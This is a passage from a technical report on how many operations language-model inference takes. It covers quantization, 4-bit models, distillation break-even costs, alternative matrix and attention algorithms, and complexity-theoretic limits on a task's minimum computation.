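The FP4 values 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 all become whole numbers when doubled. The row in the example becomes 2, −12, 6 and 1, and its scale is halved from 0.125 to 0.0625. Multiplying the row by 2, 1, −1 and 3 and adding the products now takes only integer operations and gives −11. Multiplying −11 by 0.0625 gives −0.6875, the same result as before.

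Kang, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Integer-Exact Microscaling*, use this to run MXFP4 models on Apple's M5 chip, which had no FP4 units available in the software version they tested. A matrix row usually contains many groups with different scales. If the largest scale is at most eight times the smallest, the whole row fits into 8-bit integers with a single scale. Between 97.9 and 99.97 percent of rows in seven real models met that condition. Kang and colleagues also quantized the activations to 8-bit integers, which does introduce some error.

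On Apple's M5 chip, multiplying two 8-bit integers was 1.8 to 2 times as fast as multiplying two 16-bit floating-point numbers. Multiplying a 16-bit number by a 4-bit integer was slower than plain 16-bit arithmetic, because the chip converts the integer first. On a dense model, a system that multiplied integers by integers processed prompts 1.34 to 1.74 times as fast as Apple's software.

A count of only floating-point operations omits nearly all of this arithmetic. The table compares three ways of running an MXFP4 file on the agent task, excluding attention. The last column weights each operation by the width of the numbers multiplied, with a 16-bit operation counting as one.

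| How the stack runs the weights | Floating-point operations | Precision-weighted count |
|---|---|---|
| Expands them to 16 bits | 6.8 × 10¹⁵ | 6.8 × 10¹⁵ |
| Converts them to 8-bit integers, with 8-bit activations | about 2 × 10¹³ | 3.4 × 10¹⁵ |
| Multiplies them in FP4, with 4-bit activations | 6.8 × 10¹⁵ | 1.7 × 10¹⁵ |

The few floating-point operations left in the second row come from the final step, which scores the possible next tokens and which Kang and colleagues keep in 16 bits. They also keep attention in 16 bits, so another 3.1 × 10¹⁵ floating-point operations would remain in a long task like this one. All three rows involve nearly the same number of multiplications and additions, but a rule that counts only floating-point operations would miss almost all of the second stack's work outside attention. A rule based on the width of the stored weights would treat all three stacks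 alike.

### Accuracy by bit width

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, tested how much accuracy reasoning models lose when quantized. These models write a long chain of thought before they answer, so small errors can build up over thousands of tokens. The study covers models from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on three sets of maths problems, one of science questions and one of programming tasks. The table gives the change in average score, in percentage points, for four models that DeepSeek distilled from R1. The weight-only rows use AWQ, which protects the weights that most influence the output, and the others use FlatQuant, which smooths out extreme values before quantizing.

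| Quantization | 1.5B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit weights, activations and KV cache | −0.4 | +0.9 | −1.3 | +0.1 |
| 4-bit weights only | −1.4 | −1.1 | −1.9 | −0.8 |
| 3-bit weights only | −16.6 | −6.8 | −5.3 | −3.2 |
| 4-bit weights, activations and KV cache | −10.3 | −10.4 | −4.5 | −2.3 |

Quantizing to 8 bits caused no loss that the tests could detect, and 4-bit weights lowered scores by one or two points. Below 4 bits, scores drop most for small models. *K2-Horizon* reports a similar pattern. In a common 4-bit format, its 32-billion-parameter model matched or exceeded the original's score, while the 3.7-billion-parameter model lost 6.9 points.

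Quantization lowers accuracy more on harder problems. With everything in 4 bits, the 32-billion-parameter model lost 4.2 points on competition maths, 1.4 on a mixed set of maths problems and nothing on school maths. A provider that tested only school maths would conclude that the quantized model was as good as the original.

Accuracy depends on the format as well as the number of bits. *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (2025) quantized the weights of Llama-3.1-8B by simple rounding. The model's score on school maths fell from 85.1 percent to 82.3 percent with NVFP4, 81.8 percent with INT4 and 80.4 percent with MXFP4.

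### Do quantized models write longer answers?

If a quantized model needs more tokens to reach an answer, it performs more operations per task, even though the number of operations per token stays the same. The extra tokens appear in the log, unlike rejected guesses in speculative decoding, so they raise both the model FLOPs and the executed FLOPs.

*Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* found that outputs did not get longer with 8-bit quantization or 4-bit weights, but did with 3-bit weights or with everything in 4 bits, mostly in small models. Its abstract states only that quantized models do not produce longer outputs. In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026) tested some of the same models at Meta and found a similar result.

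Lian and colleagues do find that the chain of thought gets longer at 4 bits. They quantized only the weights of newer Qwen3 models and tested them at temperature zero on six sets of reasoning problems, with at most 100 questions from each. The table shows the average change in length.

| Method | Qwen3-4B, 4-bit | Qwen3-4B, 3-bit | Qwen3-30B, 4-bit | Qwen3-30B, 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rounding | +43% | not tested | +43% | not tested |
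| AWQ | +8% | +276% | +14% | +33% |
| GPTQ | +12% | +49% | +4% | +19% |
| HQQ | +6% | +292% | +4% | +60% |

The studies disagree less than their summaries suggest. With each of the three more careful methods, 4-bit weights made outputs 4 to 14 percent longer on average, a difference small enough to look "closely aligned" on a chart of output lengths. The exact averages are not very reliable, because there were few questions and results with these methods ranged from 7 percent shorter to 36 percent longer on single sets of problems. The increase at 3 bits is too large and consistent to be noise.

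Longer answers can cancel the speed gained from quantization. Lian and colleagues used a 4-bit program that produced 1.2 to 1.4 times as many tokens per second as BF16, but Qwen3-4B took 292 seconds to finish one set of problems in 4 bits and 285 seconds in BF16.

They also ran an agent benchmark in which the model calls tools over several turns. Dividing the tokens per task by the success rate gives the tokens used per solved task.

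| Model and precision | Success rate | Reasoning tokens per task | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, BF16 | 52.1% | 6,556 | 12,600 |
| Qwen3-4B, 4-bit | 50.9% | 7,425 | 14,600 |
| Qwen3-4B, 3-bit | 31.4% | 7,455 | 23,800 |
| Qwen3-30B, BF16 | 55.9% | 5,351 | 9,600 |
| Qwen3-30B, 4-bit | 54.1% | 5,488 | 10,100 |
| Qwen3-30B, 3-bit | 47.3% | 6,611 | 14,000 |

With 4-bit weights, the smaller model therefore used 16 percent more decoding operations per solved task and the larger one 6 percent more. At 3 bits, the increases were 89 and 46 percent. The number of tool calls hardly changed.

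Longer answers matter less in the running example because most of the tokens come from prompts and tools. If the model generated 13 percent more tokens, as the 4-bit Qwen3-4B did, the fully cached total would rise by just under 3 percent. Restarting a failed task would add far more FLOPs.

### Why the extra tokens rarely help

Lotfi and colleagues studied the errors a 1.5-billion-parameter model made on 500 maths problems. In BF16, it gave 72 wrong answers, and in 19 of them it had reached the right answer and then abandoned it. With 3-bit AWQ, it gave 265 wrong answers and had abandoned the right one in 139 of them. Lotfi and colleagues sorted the errors with an AI judge, whose instructions they had tuned until it agreed with people more than 95 percent of the time.

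Quantization changed the model's probabilities most where the original model's next-token prediction was already uncertain. At such points, words like "Wait" and "Alternatively" are often among the candidates, and a small shift is enough to select one and start a new line of reasoning. Rounding causes the same near-tie problem at temperature zero, but the errors from quantization are much larger.

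Lotfi and colleagues tested lowering the scores of 50 such words at every step. This shortened the answers substantially and required no extra passes through the model.

| 1.5B model on 500 maths problems | Accuracy | Tokens per answer | Tokens per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 85.6% | 5,200 | 6,100 |
| 3-bit weights (GPTQ) | 71.6% | 6,800 | 9,500 |
| 4-bit weights, activations and KV cache | 66.4% | 8,000 | 12,000 |
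| 3-bit weights (AWQ) | 47.0% | 23,400 | 49,800 |
| 3-bit weights (AWQ), hesitation words penalized | 61.2% | 12,900 | 21,100 |

The worst version uses eight times as many operations per correct answer as the original, although it uses the same number per token. Quantization changes larger models much less. A 14-billion-parameter model with everything in 4 bits had the same average accuracy as in BF16 and wrote slightly shorter answers.

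In an extreme case, a quantized model can write almost to its token limit and solve almost nothing. *STEPQuant* (2026) describes a Kimi model that keeps part of its memory of the text in a recurrent state, a fixed-size summary it updates with every token. With that state stored uniformly in 4 bits, the model averaged 63,400 tokens per competition maths problem, close to the limit of 65,536, and its accuracy was near zero.

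The way a developer quantizes the model can matter as much as the number of bits. Methods such as GPTQ run sample text through the model to choose the rounded weights. When Lian and colleagues switched the sample text for a 3-bit Qwen3-4B from Wikipedia articles to worked maths solutions, average accuracy rose from 28 to 65 percent and the average chain of thought shrank from 30,000 to 12,000 tokens.

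Quantization-aware training, which trains the model to work with short numbers, helped further. With it, the same 3-bit model reached 68 percent with 9,500 tokens, compared with 73 percent and 8,500 in BF16. *Right On Q* (2026) trains the quantized model on its own answers. Its 2-bit Qwen3-4B had a higher average score than any 2-bit Qwen3-8B made with the other methods the paper tested, so better training made up for having half the parameters and using half the operations per token.

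### Models that only exist in 4 bits

Several developers now include quantization in training and release the result in 4 bits. The survey *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) lists three large mixture-of-experts models of this kind:

- OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b stores its experts in MXFP4.
- Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking stores most of its experts in INT4 and the rest of the model in BF16.
- DeepSeek's 4-bit release stores its experts in FP4 and most other parameters in FP8.

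OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 116.8 billion parameters for the larger model, of which 5.1 billion are active for each token. At 16 bits per parameter, the model would take up 234 gigabytes. The released file takes up about 65 gigabytes and fits on a single 80-gigabyte GPU. The model uses about 10¹⁰ operations per token at either file size.

The 4-bit weights of these models are the original, with no higher-precision version to compare them with. Software that expands gpt-oss's weights to 16 bits gets the same values in a longer format. If the developer quantized the weights before release, running them as released doesn't make the output less faithful to the model. A provider can still change the model by quantizing the activations or the KV cache, or by converting the weights to another format.

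A precision-weighted operation count for a mixed-precision model must treat each component separately, because a token passes through matrices with different bit widths. In gpt-oss, the experts hold more than 90 percent of all parameters, but a token uses only a few experts and all of the 16-bit attention matrices. The 16-bit share of the arithmetic for each token is therefore larger than the 16-bit share of the model file.

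### Distillation replaces the model

In distillation, a smaller student model learns to imitate a large teacher model's answers, or the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token. The student succeeds at most as often as its teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 40 percent fewer parameters, according to Epoch AI.

An 8-billion-parameter student uses 1.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs per token, not counting attention. With full cache reuse, it would process the agent task's 48,500 tokens in 7.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs, 8.75 times fewer than the 70-billion-parameter teacher. Including attention makes the reduction smaller, because attention shrinks less than the parameter count. If the student has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, its attention takes a fifth as many FLOPs as the teacher's, and the totals are 1.4 × 10¹⁵ for the student and 9.9 × 10¹⁵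 for the teacher, a factor of about seven.

The student may fail more often than the teacher, or need to reason longer to succeed. The table assumes that the teacher always succeeds, that checking whether an attempt worked takes no computation, and that each retry starts from scratch. Under these assumptions, a student that succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average. The table also assumes that all the student's reasoning stays in the context.

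| Who does the task, and how | FLOPs without attention | FLOPs with attention |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 6.8 × 10¹⁵ | 9.9 × 10¹⁵ |
| Student, same tokens | 7.8 × 10¹⁴ | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ |
| Student, same tokens, succeeds half the time | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ | 2.8 × 10¹⁵ |
| Student, writes 7 times as much | 1.7 × 10¹⁵ | 4.8 × 10¹⁵ |
| Student, writes 7 times as much, succeeds half the time | 3.5 × 10¹⁵ | 9.6 × 10¹⁵ |
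| Student, writes 15 times as much | 3.0 × 10¹⁵ | 1.2 × 10¹⁶ |

The student uses fewer operations than the teacher in every row under the 2N rule. If attention is also counted, a student that writes 15 times as much as the teacher uses a quarter more operations, because its context grows to 188,500 tokens and every new token attends to all of it. Dropping old reasoning from the context would avoid much of this.

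Assuming that the check uses no FLOPs is generous. For code, running some tests may be enough. If the teacher has to check the work itself, this takes little compute only if it can judge the result from a small part of the student's log. To read the complete log, the teacher would process 48,500 tokens and use 6.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs, as many as it would have used to do the task.

### A larger student or a longer answer?

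The factors of 7 and 15 come from an experiment with student models of different sizes. In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) asked whether a given amount of computation is better used on a student that reasons at length or on a larger one that answers directly.

A single teacher model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, whose reasoning can be turned on and off, answered each prompt twice, once with a chain of thought and once without. Separate students were trained on the two kinds of answer, at five sizes from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and tested on 18 benchmarks. The main training set contained 1.3 million general-purpose prompts.

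Students of the same size usually scored higher with reasoning than without it. On maths problems with open-ended answers, the 3-billion-parameter student scored 55.4 percent with reasoning and 39.9 percent without. Its score with reasoning was also higher than the 53.6 percent scored by the 14-billion-parameter student that answered directly.

At equal FLOPs, the direct students did as well as or better than the reasoning students in most comparisons, because reasoning made the answers 7 to 15 times as long. A 3-billion-parameter student that writes seven times as many tokens as a 14-billion-parameter one uses 1.5 times as many operations for its answer. On multiple-choice questions about code, a 3-billion-parameter reasoning student used ten times the inference computation of a 7-billion-parameter direct student with similar accuracy. Reasoning was competitive on open-ended tasks, and from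 7 billion parameters upwards it gave the best accuracy for the computation used.

Wrong answers were 1.5 to 2 times as long as right ones at every size. Small students fail more often, so they produce more of these long answers, which use the most operations. Stopping long answers early didn't help, because the loss in accuracy offset the reduction in operations.

When a quarter to a half of the shuffled training examples contained reasoning, student models improved on maths and still wrote short answers. With a larger share, they switched to long reasoning in almost all their answers.

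No student matched the teacher. On open-ended maths, the 14-billion-parameter reasoning student scored 74.7 percent after general-purpose training and 81.3 percent after training on maths problems instead, compared with the teacher's 92.1 percent. The student has about one-seventeenth of the teacher's parameters, but it uses only 36 percent fewer operations per token because the teacher is a mixture-of-experts model that activates 22 billion parameters per token. Comparing total parameter counts can therefore greatly overstate the savings from distilling a mixture-of-experts model.

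### When does the student repay its training?

Producing a student takes computation that the per-task totals don't include. Epoch AI names three parts: training the teacher, generating the teacher's outputs and training the student. If the teacher and a pretrained 8-billion-parameter model to start from already exist for other reasons, only the last two parts remain.

Liu and colleagues note that DeepSeek used 800,000 samples to distil R1 into smaller models. If each sample has 4,000 tokens, that is 3.2 billion tokens. Generating them with the 70-billion-parameter teacher takes 4.5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so training the student on one pass through the samples takes 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. Generation and training together take 6.0 × 10²⁰ FLOPs.

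The student saves 6.8 × 10¹⁵ − 7.8 × 10¹⁴ = 6.0 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs per task, so it takes 100,000 tasks to save as many FLOPs as distillation used. At 20 calls per task, that is 2 million calls, between five and six times as many as the 43 developers in *TraceLab* made in all their logged sessions. A busy service would reach that number quickly, but a company that distils a student for a few hundred internal tasks would use more FLOPs than it saved.

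The answer depends heavily on how the student behaves and on the stack that serves it.

| Assumption | Saving per task (FLOPs) | Tasks to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Same tokens, always succeeds | 6.0 × 10¹⁵ | 100,000 |
| Writes 7 times as much | 5.1 × 10¹⁵ | 119,000 |
| Writes 7 times as much, succeeds half the time | 3.3 × 10¹⁵ | 181,000 |
| The same, counting attention in the tasks | 2.3 × 10¹⁴ | 2.6 million |
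| Writes 15 times as much, counting attention | none | never |
| Same tokens, but no cache reuse between calls | 7.3 × 10¹⁶ | 8,200 |

Without reuse between calls, each task takes twelve times as many token passes, so replacing the teacher saves twelve times as many FLOPs. With a good prefix cache, distillation therefore saves fewer FLOPs per task.

Pretraining the student as well, on 15 trillion tokens for example, would take another 7.2 × 10²³ FLOPs. Breaking even would then take about 120 million tasks, even if the student never failed.

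## Does a task have a minimum number of operations?

For a single task, the smallest possible number of operations is close to zero, because a program can print an answer that someone worked out earlier. To get a more useful minimum, we also have to count something else, such as the length of the program or the work of preparing it. Theorists have proposed ways to do this, but they are far too coarse for us to determine whether the 20-call agent task should take 7 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs or 8 × 10¹⁶.

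Four different things might have an operation count.

| | What it is | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Task | A goal, with a test for success | Answer the user's question correctly |
| Function | A rule that gives an output for every possible input | The 70-billion-parameter model's rule for turning any text into probabilities for the next token |
| Algorithm | A step-by-step method for computing a function | Process each token once, store its keys and values, and multiply matrices in the ordinary way |
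| Execution | One run of an algorithm on a machine | Tuesday's run on two H100s, with whatever was in the cache |

An execution has a definite operation count, even if nobody recorded it. An algorithm has a definite count for each input once any random draws are fixed (speculative decoding needs more rounds when the draws lead to more rejected tokens). A function has no single count, because many algorithms can compute it. The count for a task can vary even more, because several functions can accomplish it. For example, the 8-billion-parameter student and its teacher compute different functions, but both may answer the question correctly.

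### One function, several counts

Matrix multiplication is the main operation in a language model, and it has more than one algorithm. Take two 2 × 2 matrices, one with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the other with rows (e, f) and (g, h). The ordinary method computes each of the four results as a sum of two products, such as ae + bg, so it takes 8 multiplications and 4 additions. In 1969, the mathematician Volker Strassen found a method with only 7 multiplications:

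- m₁ = (a + d)(e + h)
- m₂ = (c + d)e
- m₃ = a(f − h)
- m₄ = d(g − e)
- m₅ = (a + b)h
- m₆ = (c − a)(e + f)
- m₇ = (b − d)(g + h)

The top row of the result is m₁ + m₄ − m₅ + m₇ and m₃ + m₅. The bottom row is m₂ + m₄ and m₁ − m₂ + m₃ + m₆. For example, the top right entry is m₃ + m₅ = af − ah + ah + bh = af + bh, which is correct.

Strassen's method needs 18 additions and subtractions, so for single numbers it takes more operations in total. But the letters can also stand for blocks of a larger matrix, and multiplying two large blocks takes far more operations than adding them. The table shows the effect of cutting two n × n matrices into quarters and using Strassen's method once.

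| n | Ordinary method | Strassen's method, used once |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 25 |
| 14 | 5,292 | 5,341 |
| 16 | 7,936 | 7,872 |
| 8,192 | 1.10 × 10¹² | 0.96 × 10¹² |

For large matrices this saves an eighth of the operations, and each repeat on the blocks saves about another eighth. In the running example, using it once during prefill, where the model multiplies its matrices by many tokens at once, would lower the task's total from 6.8 × 10¹⁵ to 6.1 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs. It wouldn't help when the model decodes for a single user, because each matrix then multiplies only one list of numbers. The result is the same in exact arithmetic but rounds differently. So even the 2N rule applies to one particular algorithm, and a stack can use fewer operations without skipping any tokens.

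Some attention designs offer a much wider choice. DeepSeek-V3 uses multi-head latent attention, which caches a list of 512 numbers per token in each layer instead of full keys and values. Each layer has 128 heads, each of which compares queries with keys separately. *Hardware-Centric Analysis of DeepSeek's Multi-Head Latent Attention* (Geens and Verhelst, 2025) writes this comparison as a product of four factors: a compressed query, a matrix that expands queries, a matrix that expands keys, and the cached lists. The stack can multiply any two neighbouring factors first and get the same result, as with 2 × 3 × 4, but the amount of work depends on the order. The table gives the count for one new token and 48,500 cached tokens in one layer, calculated from the matrix sizes in the paper. Like the paper, it leaves out the handling of token positions.

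| Order of multiplication | Operations | Weights read |
|---|---|---|
| Expand all cached lists into keys, then compare | 8.2 × 10¹¹ | 34 million |
| Recompute: combine the two matrices again at every step | 3.2 × 10¹⁰ | 34 million |
| Reuse: combine the two matrices once and store the result | 6.6 × 10⁹ | 101 million |
| Work from left to right, starting with the query | 6.4 × 10⁹ | 34 million |

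The recompute order takes fewer operations than expanding the cache at typical context lengths, but with these sizes it takes five times as many as the reuse mode or working from left to right. Geens and Verhelst nevertheless describe it as the order with the fewest operations at those lengths. All four orders use the same trained weights, so a stack can switch between them while it runs.

*ReplaySSM* (Liou, Nover and colleagues, 2026) regroups a product in a similar way for state-space layers. Several recent models, including Qwen3.8 and Kimi K3, combine these layers with attention. Instead of a growing KV cache, a state-space layer keeps a fixed-size table of numbers called the state. Each new token has a value list v and a key list k. The layer multiplies every number in v by every number in k and adds the products to the state. To get its output, the layer multiplies the state by a query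 q.

Suppose the state starts at zero, v = (2, 3), k = (1, 4) and q = (5, 6). The state becomes a table with rows (2, 8) and (3, 12), and multiplying it by q gives (58, 87). These two steps take 10 operations. The layer could also take the dot product of k and q first, which is 5 + 24 = 29, and then multiply v by 29. This also gives (58, 87), but takes only 5 operations because the layer never builds the table.

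ReplaySSM keeps an older copy of the state and a buffer of the inputs that have arrived since. It can either rebuild the current state from these or compute only the output. The table applies the paper's formulas to one head of a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model, with 12 tokens in the buffer.

| Method | One new token | Four draft tokens to check |
|---|---|---|
| Update the state after every token (conventional) | 41,000 | 164,000 |
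| Rebuild the state from the buffer | 246,000 | 393,000 |
| Compute only the output | 21,000 | 90,000 |

Liou and colleagues report that, for four draft tokens, computing only the output from the buffer takes less than a quarter of the operations needed to build the states from it. Compared with conventional decoding, the reduction is only 1.8-fold, and the table doesn't count the operations ReplaySSM needs to fold the buffer into the stored state from time to time. The outputs are equal apart from rounding.

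### The answer in a table

All of these algorithms run the model, but a program that only has to answer one question doesn't need to. It can store the 10,000 tokens that the agent would write, then print them without any floating-point operations. A serving system that stores finished replies does much the same thing.

This works for one question or for a list of common ones, but not for everything the model can do. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁹⁵ possible prompts of 19 tokens, more than the number of atoms in the visible universe, which Leonid Levin's *Fundamentals of Computing* (2020) puts below 2³⁰⁶, or about 10⁹².

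We could count the FLOPs used to prepare the table as well as those used to look up the answer. If the model needed 6.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs to work out a reply, and a million users then receive it, preparation adds 6.8 × 10⁹ FLOPs to each use. The minimum then depends on how many people ask the question, which is unrelated to the question's difficulty.

Counting only floating-point operations creates another loophole. A computer can do any calculation with integers, as the 4-bit models did for almost all of their arithmetic, so the minimum number of floating-point operations is zero for every function. The theory below avoids this by counting all elementary steps.

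### Functions with no best program

Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that some functions have no fastest program. As Asperti (2015) states the theorem in *The Speedup Theorem in a Primitive Recursive Framework*, for any computable speedup, such as from T steps to log₂ T, there is a function for which every program can be replaced by another that is faster by at least that much on all but finitely many inputs.

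If one program for such a function takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps on some very large input, another may take 1,000 and a third about 10. These speedups can't continue forever on a single input. Each faster program has a finite number of inputs on which it isn't faster, and as the programs improve, the speedup begins at larger and larger inputs.

Asperti's proof shows where the speed comes from. It starts by numbering all possible programs 0, 1, 2 and so on. Computing the function f for an input x means running the programs numbered below x, each with a time limit that is much lower for higher-numbered programs. Whenever a program finishes within its limit for the first time, f(x) is set larger than that program's output. A program that finishes in time therefore can't compute f. So if program 500 does compute f, it must take longer than its limit on every input above 500.

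A faster program for f can skip programs 0 to 500. Each of them affects f for at most one input, so the faster program can store f's values for those inputs in a table instead of computing them, and run only the later programs, whose limits are much lower. But there is no general way to work out in advance the last input the table must cover, because a search for it may never end.

Asperti concludes that a computable function does not in general have an inherent complexity. Hartmanis and Hopcroft (1971), in *An Overview of the Theory of Computational Complexity*, treat complexity as a property of algorithms for the same reason. They point out an odd consequence: however much faster one computer is than another, there are functions where, for every program on the fast one, a different program on the slow one is faster.

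Blum's theorem is weaker evidence about ordinary tasks. *Conspiracies between Learning Algorithms, Circuit Lower Bounds and Pseudorandomness* (2016) notes that his functions are artificial, and *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) reports that researchers widely believe no natural problem behaves like them. The theorem also doesn't apply to a deployed model, because the model accepts prompts only up to a fixed length and so has finitely many inputs. Some program for it must have the lowest operation count, since counts are whole numbers, but that program might be a table too large to build or one that nobody will ever find.

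Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, avoids Blum's theorem by considering only provably correct programs. He describes a single algorithm that searches for proofs and programs at the same time. It takes at most five times as long as the fastest provably correct program, plus a lower-order term. For a real task, that term would be enormous, so the algorithm doesn't provide a usable minimum.

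### Charging for the program

A measure that Levin introduced in 1984, called Kt, charges for the length of a program as well as its running time. *Information in propositional proofs and algorithmic proof search* (2021) gives the formula. For an output x,

Kt(x) = the smallest value of (program length in bits + log₂ of the number of steps),

taken over all programs that produce x, with the logarithm rounded up. One extra bit of program therefore costs as much as a doubling of the running time. A program that contains x and prints it is always an option, so Kt(x) can't be much larger than the length of x.

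In the running example, each token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 16.6 bits, so a program that prints the agent's 10,000 tokens needs about 166,000 bits. The model's weights take 1.1 trillion bits. Even when storage is counted, printing the answer is far better for a single task. A table of replies becomes larger than the weights only after about 6.7 million different tasks, or more if the replies can be compressed.

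A conditional version of Kt takes some information as given and doesn't count it toward the program's length. If the weights, the first prompt and the tool results are given, a short program that runs the model scores lower than one that prints the answer. But the score then barely changes with the number of operations. The task's 6.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs with full reuse of caches contribute 53 bits, and its 4.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs with no cache contribute 66. This 6,000-fold difference, which an inference cap would need to detect, adds only 13 bits.

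The relative weight of program length and running time is also a choice. *Algorithmic Thermodynamics* (2010) shows that Kt belongs to a continuous family of measures that weight the two differently. It also notes that Kt has the advantage of being computable, unlike Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program regardless of how long it runs.

The physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure, logical depth, that more directly rules out a program that just prints the answer. In *What increases when a self organizing system organizes itself* (2012), he describes it as the amount of computation needed to produce an object from a near-minimal description. *On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs* defines the depth of x as the shortest running time among programs that output x and can be compressed by at most b bits, for a chosen b. If a reply has a description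 much shorter than its own text, a program that prints the text can be compressed by more than b bits, so it doesn't count.

Bennett, in *Complexity in the Universe*, gives several examples:

- A string of a million zeros is shallow because a short program prints it quickly.
- A random string is also shallow. It has no short description, so printing it is already close to the best a program can do.
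- The second million digits of pi may be deep. They have a short description, but the known short programs take a long time to produce them. Nobody has proved that they are deep.
- An old rock may be shallow if a computer could quickly simulate how it aged. A long history doesn't make an object deep if little happened in it.

In the same way, a stack can spend many operations on discarded guesses without making the reply any deeper.

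Logical depth comes closer than Kt to an operation count that is a property of the answer itself, but it is too imprecise to use as a meter. Bennett shows that it is independent of the machine only up to a polynomial, and gives an example in which one computer needs t² + 4t + 23 steps for what another does in t. If t is 6.8 × 10¹⁵, the first computer needs 4.6 × 10³¹ steps. Depth can also be impossible to calculate, because for some sequences of strings and some choices of b it grows faster than any computable function.

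### What lower bounds prove

Proving that a problem needs a certain number of operations requires ruling out every algorithm that uses fewer. Such proofs exist, but they apply to families of problems and to particular machines.

Sorting is a simple example. Ten names can be in 3,628,800 orders. Comparing two names has two possible results, so 21 comparisons have at most 2²¹ = 2,097,152 combinations of results, which is too few to distinguish all the orders. Any method that sorts every list of ten names using only pairwise comparisons therefore needs at least 22 comparisons in the worst case. This minimum doesn't apply to one particular list, because a program could store that list's sorted order.

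The minimum number of operations a task needs depends on the machine that runs it. A Turing machine is an idealized computer that reads and writes one cell of a tape at a time. Levin notes that it can't sort faster than bubble sort, whose running time grows with the square of the list's length. Machines that can follow pointers to distant parts of memory can sort in nearly linear time.

Hartmanis and Hopcroft prove a much more general bound, which holds for any reasonable way of counting steps. For any computable limit on the number of steps, there is a function that outputs only 0 or 1 and takes every program more steps than the limit on all but finitely many inputs. The proof constructs each function to differ from every function that can be computed within the limit, so it doesn't show that any everyday task is hard.

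A language model with N weights needs at least N/2 operations to produce a token, if the method has to work for any weights and each operation combines two numbers. Changing any weight can change the result, so every weight has to enter at least one operation. For the example model, the minimum is 3.5 × 10¹⁰ operations, a quarter of what the 2N rule gives. A method designed for one particular set of weights may need fewer. If every weight in a matrix were 1, a program could add up the inputs once and use the sum for every row.

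Much less is known about the minimum for prefill, which multiplies matrices by many tokens at once. The number of operations for multiplying two n × n matrices grows as n³ with the ordinary method, about n^2.81 with Strassen's and about n^2.37 with the best known methods. Nobody has proved that it must grow substantially faster than n². The methods with the slowest growth save operations only for matrices far larger than any in a language model.

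Most of this theory ignores constant factors. *On the Computational Complexity of Algorithms* shows that if a Turing machine with several tapes can compute a sequence within some time limit, another can do it within any fixed fraction of that limit. As Levin explains, the second machine uses a larger alphabet, so each symbol stands for several of the old ones and each step does more work. Counting one operation on a 64-bit number instead of eight on 8-bit numbers would have a similar effect. Theorists have good reason to ignore such factors, but they matter when there is a cap of 10¹⁶ FLOPs. In the running example, the factor of 12 from prefix caching determines whether the total stays below that cap.

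### Do FLOPs measure efficiency?

Even if a FLOP count isn't a property of the task, it may still be useful for comparing algorithms. Bozorgkhoo and Molybog measure speculative decoding in tokens per FLOP because this doesn't depend on specific hardware. They consider it more objective than running time while chips keep improving, and argue that the two are strongly correlated. Their main result is a rule for designing draft models before training them, which says that the draft model should be about 200 times smaller than the target, or about 350 million parameters for a target of 70 billion.

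The formula, however, counts only one token of the target model's computation per round, which assumes that memory access limits the chip's speed. If it counted every operation, the best number of guesses would be zero, and there would be no draft model to optimize.

In *The Efficiency Misnomer*, Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021) compare speed and theoretical FLOP counts as measures of efficiency. Speed depends on the chip, the software framework and even the programmer's skill, so it is hard to compare between papers. A FLOP count avoids this problem, but it leaves out memory access and how much of the work can run in parallel. They find that the choice of measure can change how models rank. When they enlarged a small image model, for example, adding layers looked better on some measures and widening layers looked better on others. Sparse models, which skip part of their arithmetic,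 may need orders of magnitude fewer FLOPs without a matching gain in speed.

That paper is from 2021, but the problem persists on newer chips. In *FLOPs vs Real Work*, Barba Roque and Cruz (2026) repeated an earlier experiment on convolutional layers, which process images by moving filters across them. They varied the image size, filter size and number of channels while keeping the FLOPs constant. For example, with 100 channels, a 300 × 300 image with 1 × 1 filters and a 10 × 10 image with 30 × 30 filters both take 1.8 × 10⁹ FLOPs.

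On an NVIDIA RTX 4090, layers with equal FLOPs took different amounts of time, because the chip can spread work on a large image over its cores more easily than work on a large filter. The earlier study, which used a laptop GPU from 2019, proposed a formula to correct for this. On the newer chip, running times jumped and oscillated, and the formula generally underestimated them. The experiment didn't test language models, but it shows that a correction that works on one chip may fail on another.

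Latent attention, like speculative decoding, can run faster with more operations. Geens and Verhelst simulated it for a single user on a range of chip designs. The recompute mode needs more operations than the reuse mode, but it was usually faster because it reads fewer weights. The reuse mode was faster only on chips with little arithmetic capacity for their memory speed. Which mode used less energy also depended on the chip, so the FLOP count predicted neither time nor energy. These results are simulated estimates, not measurements, and they do not cover working from left to right.

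Liou and colleagues' version of ReplaySSM for ordinary decoding rebuilds the state at every step, which takes on average about four times as many operations as the conventional update. In their measurements with 256 requests in a batch, the state-space part of the model still ran 1.46 to 1.80 times as fast as with the conventional update, because ReplaySSM wrote the state to memory far less often. With a single request, the state-space part ran at only 0.41 to 0.88 times the conventional speed.

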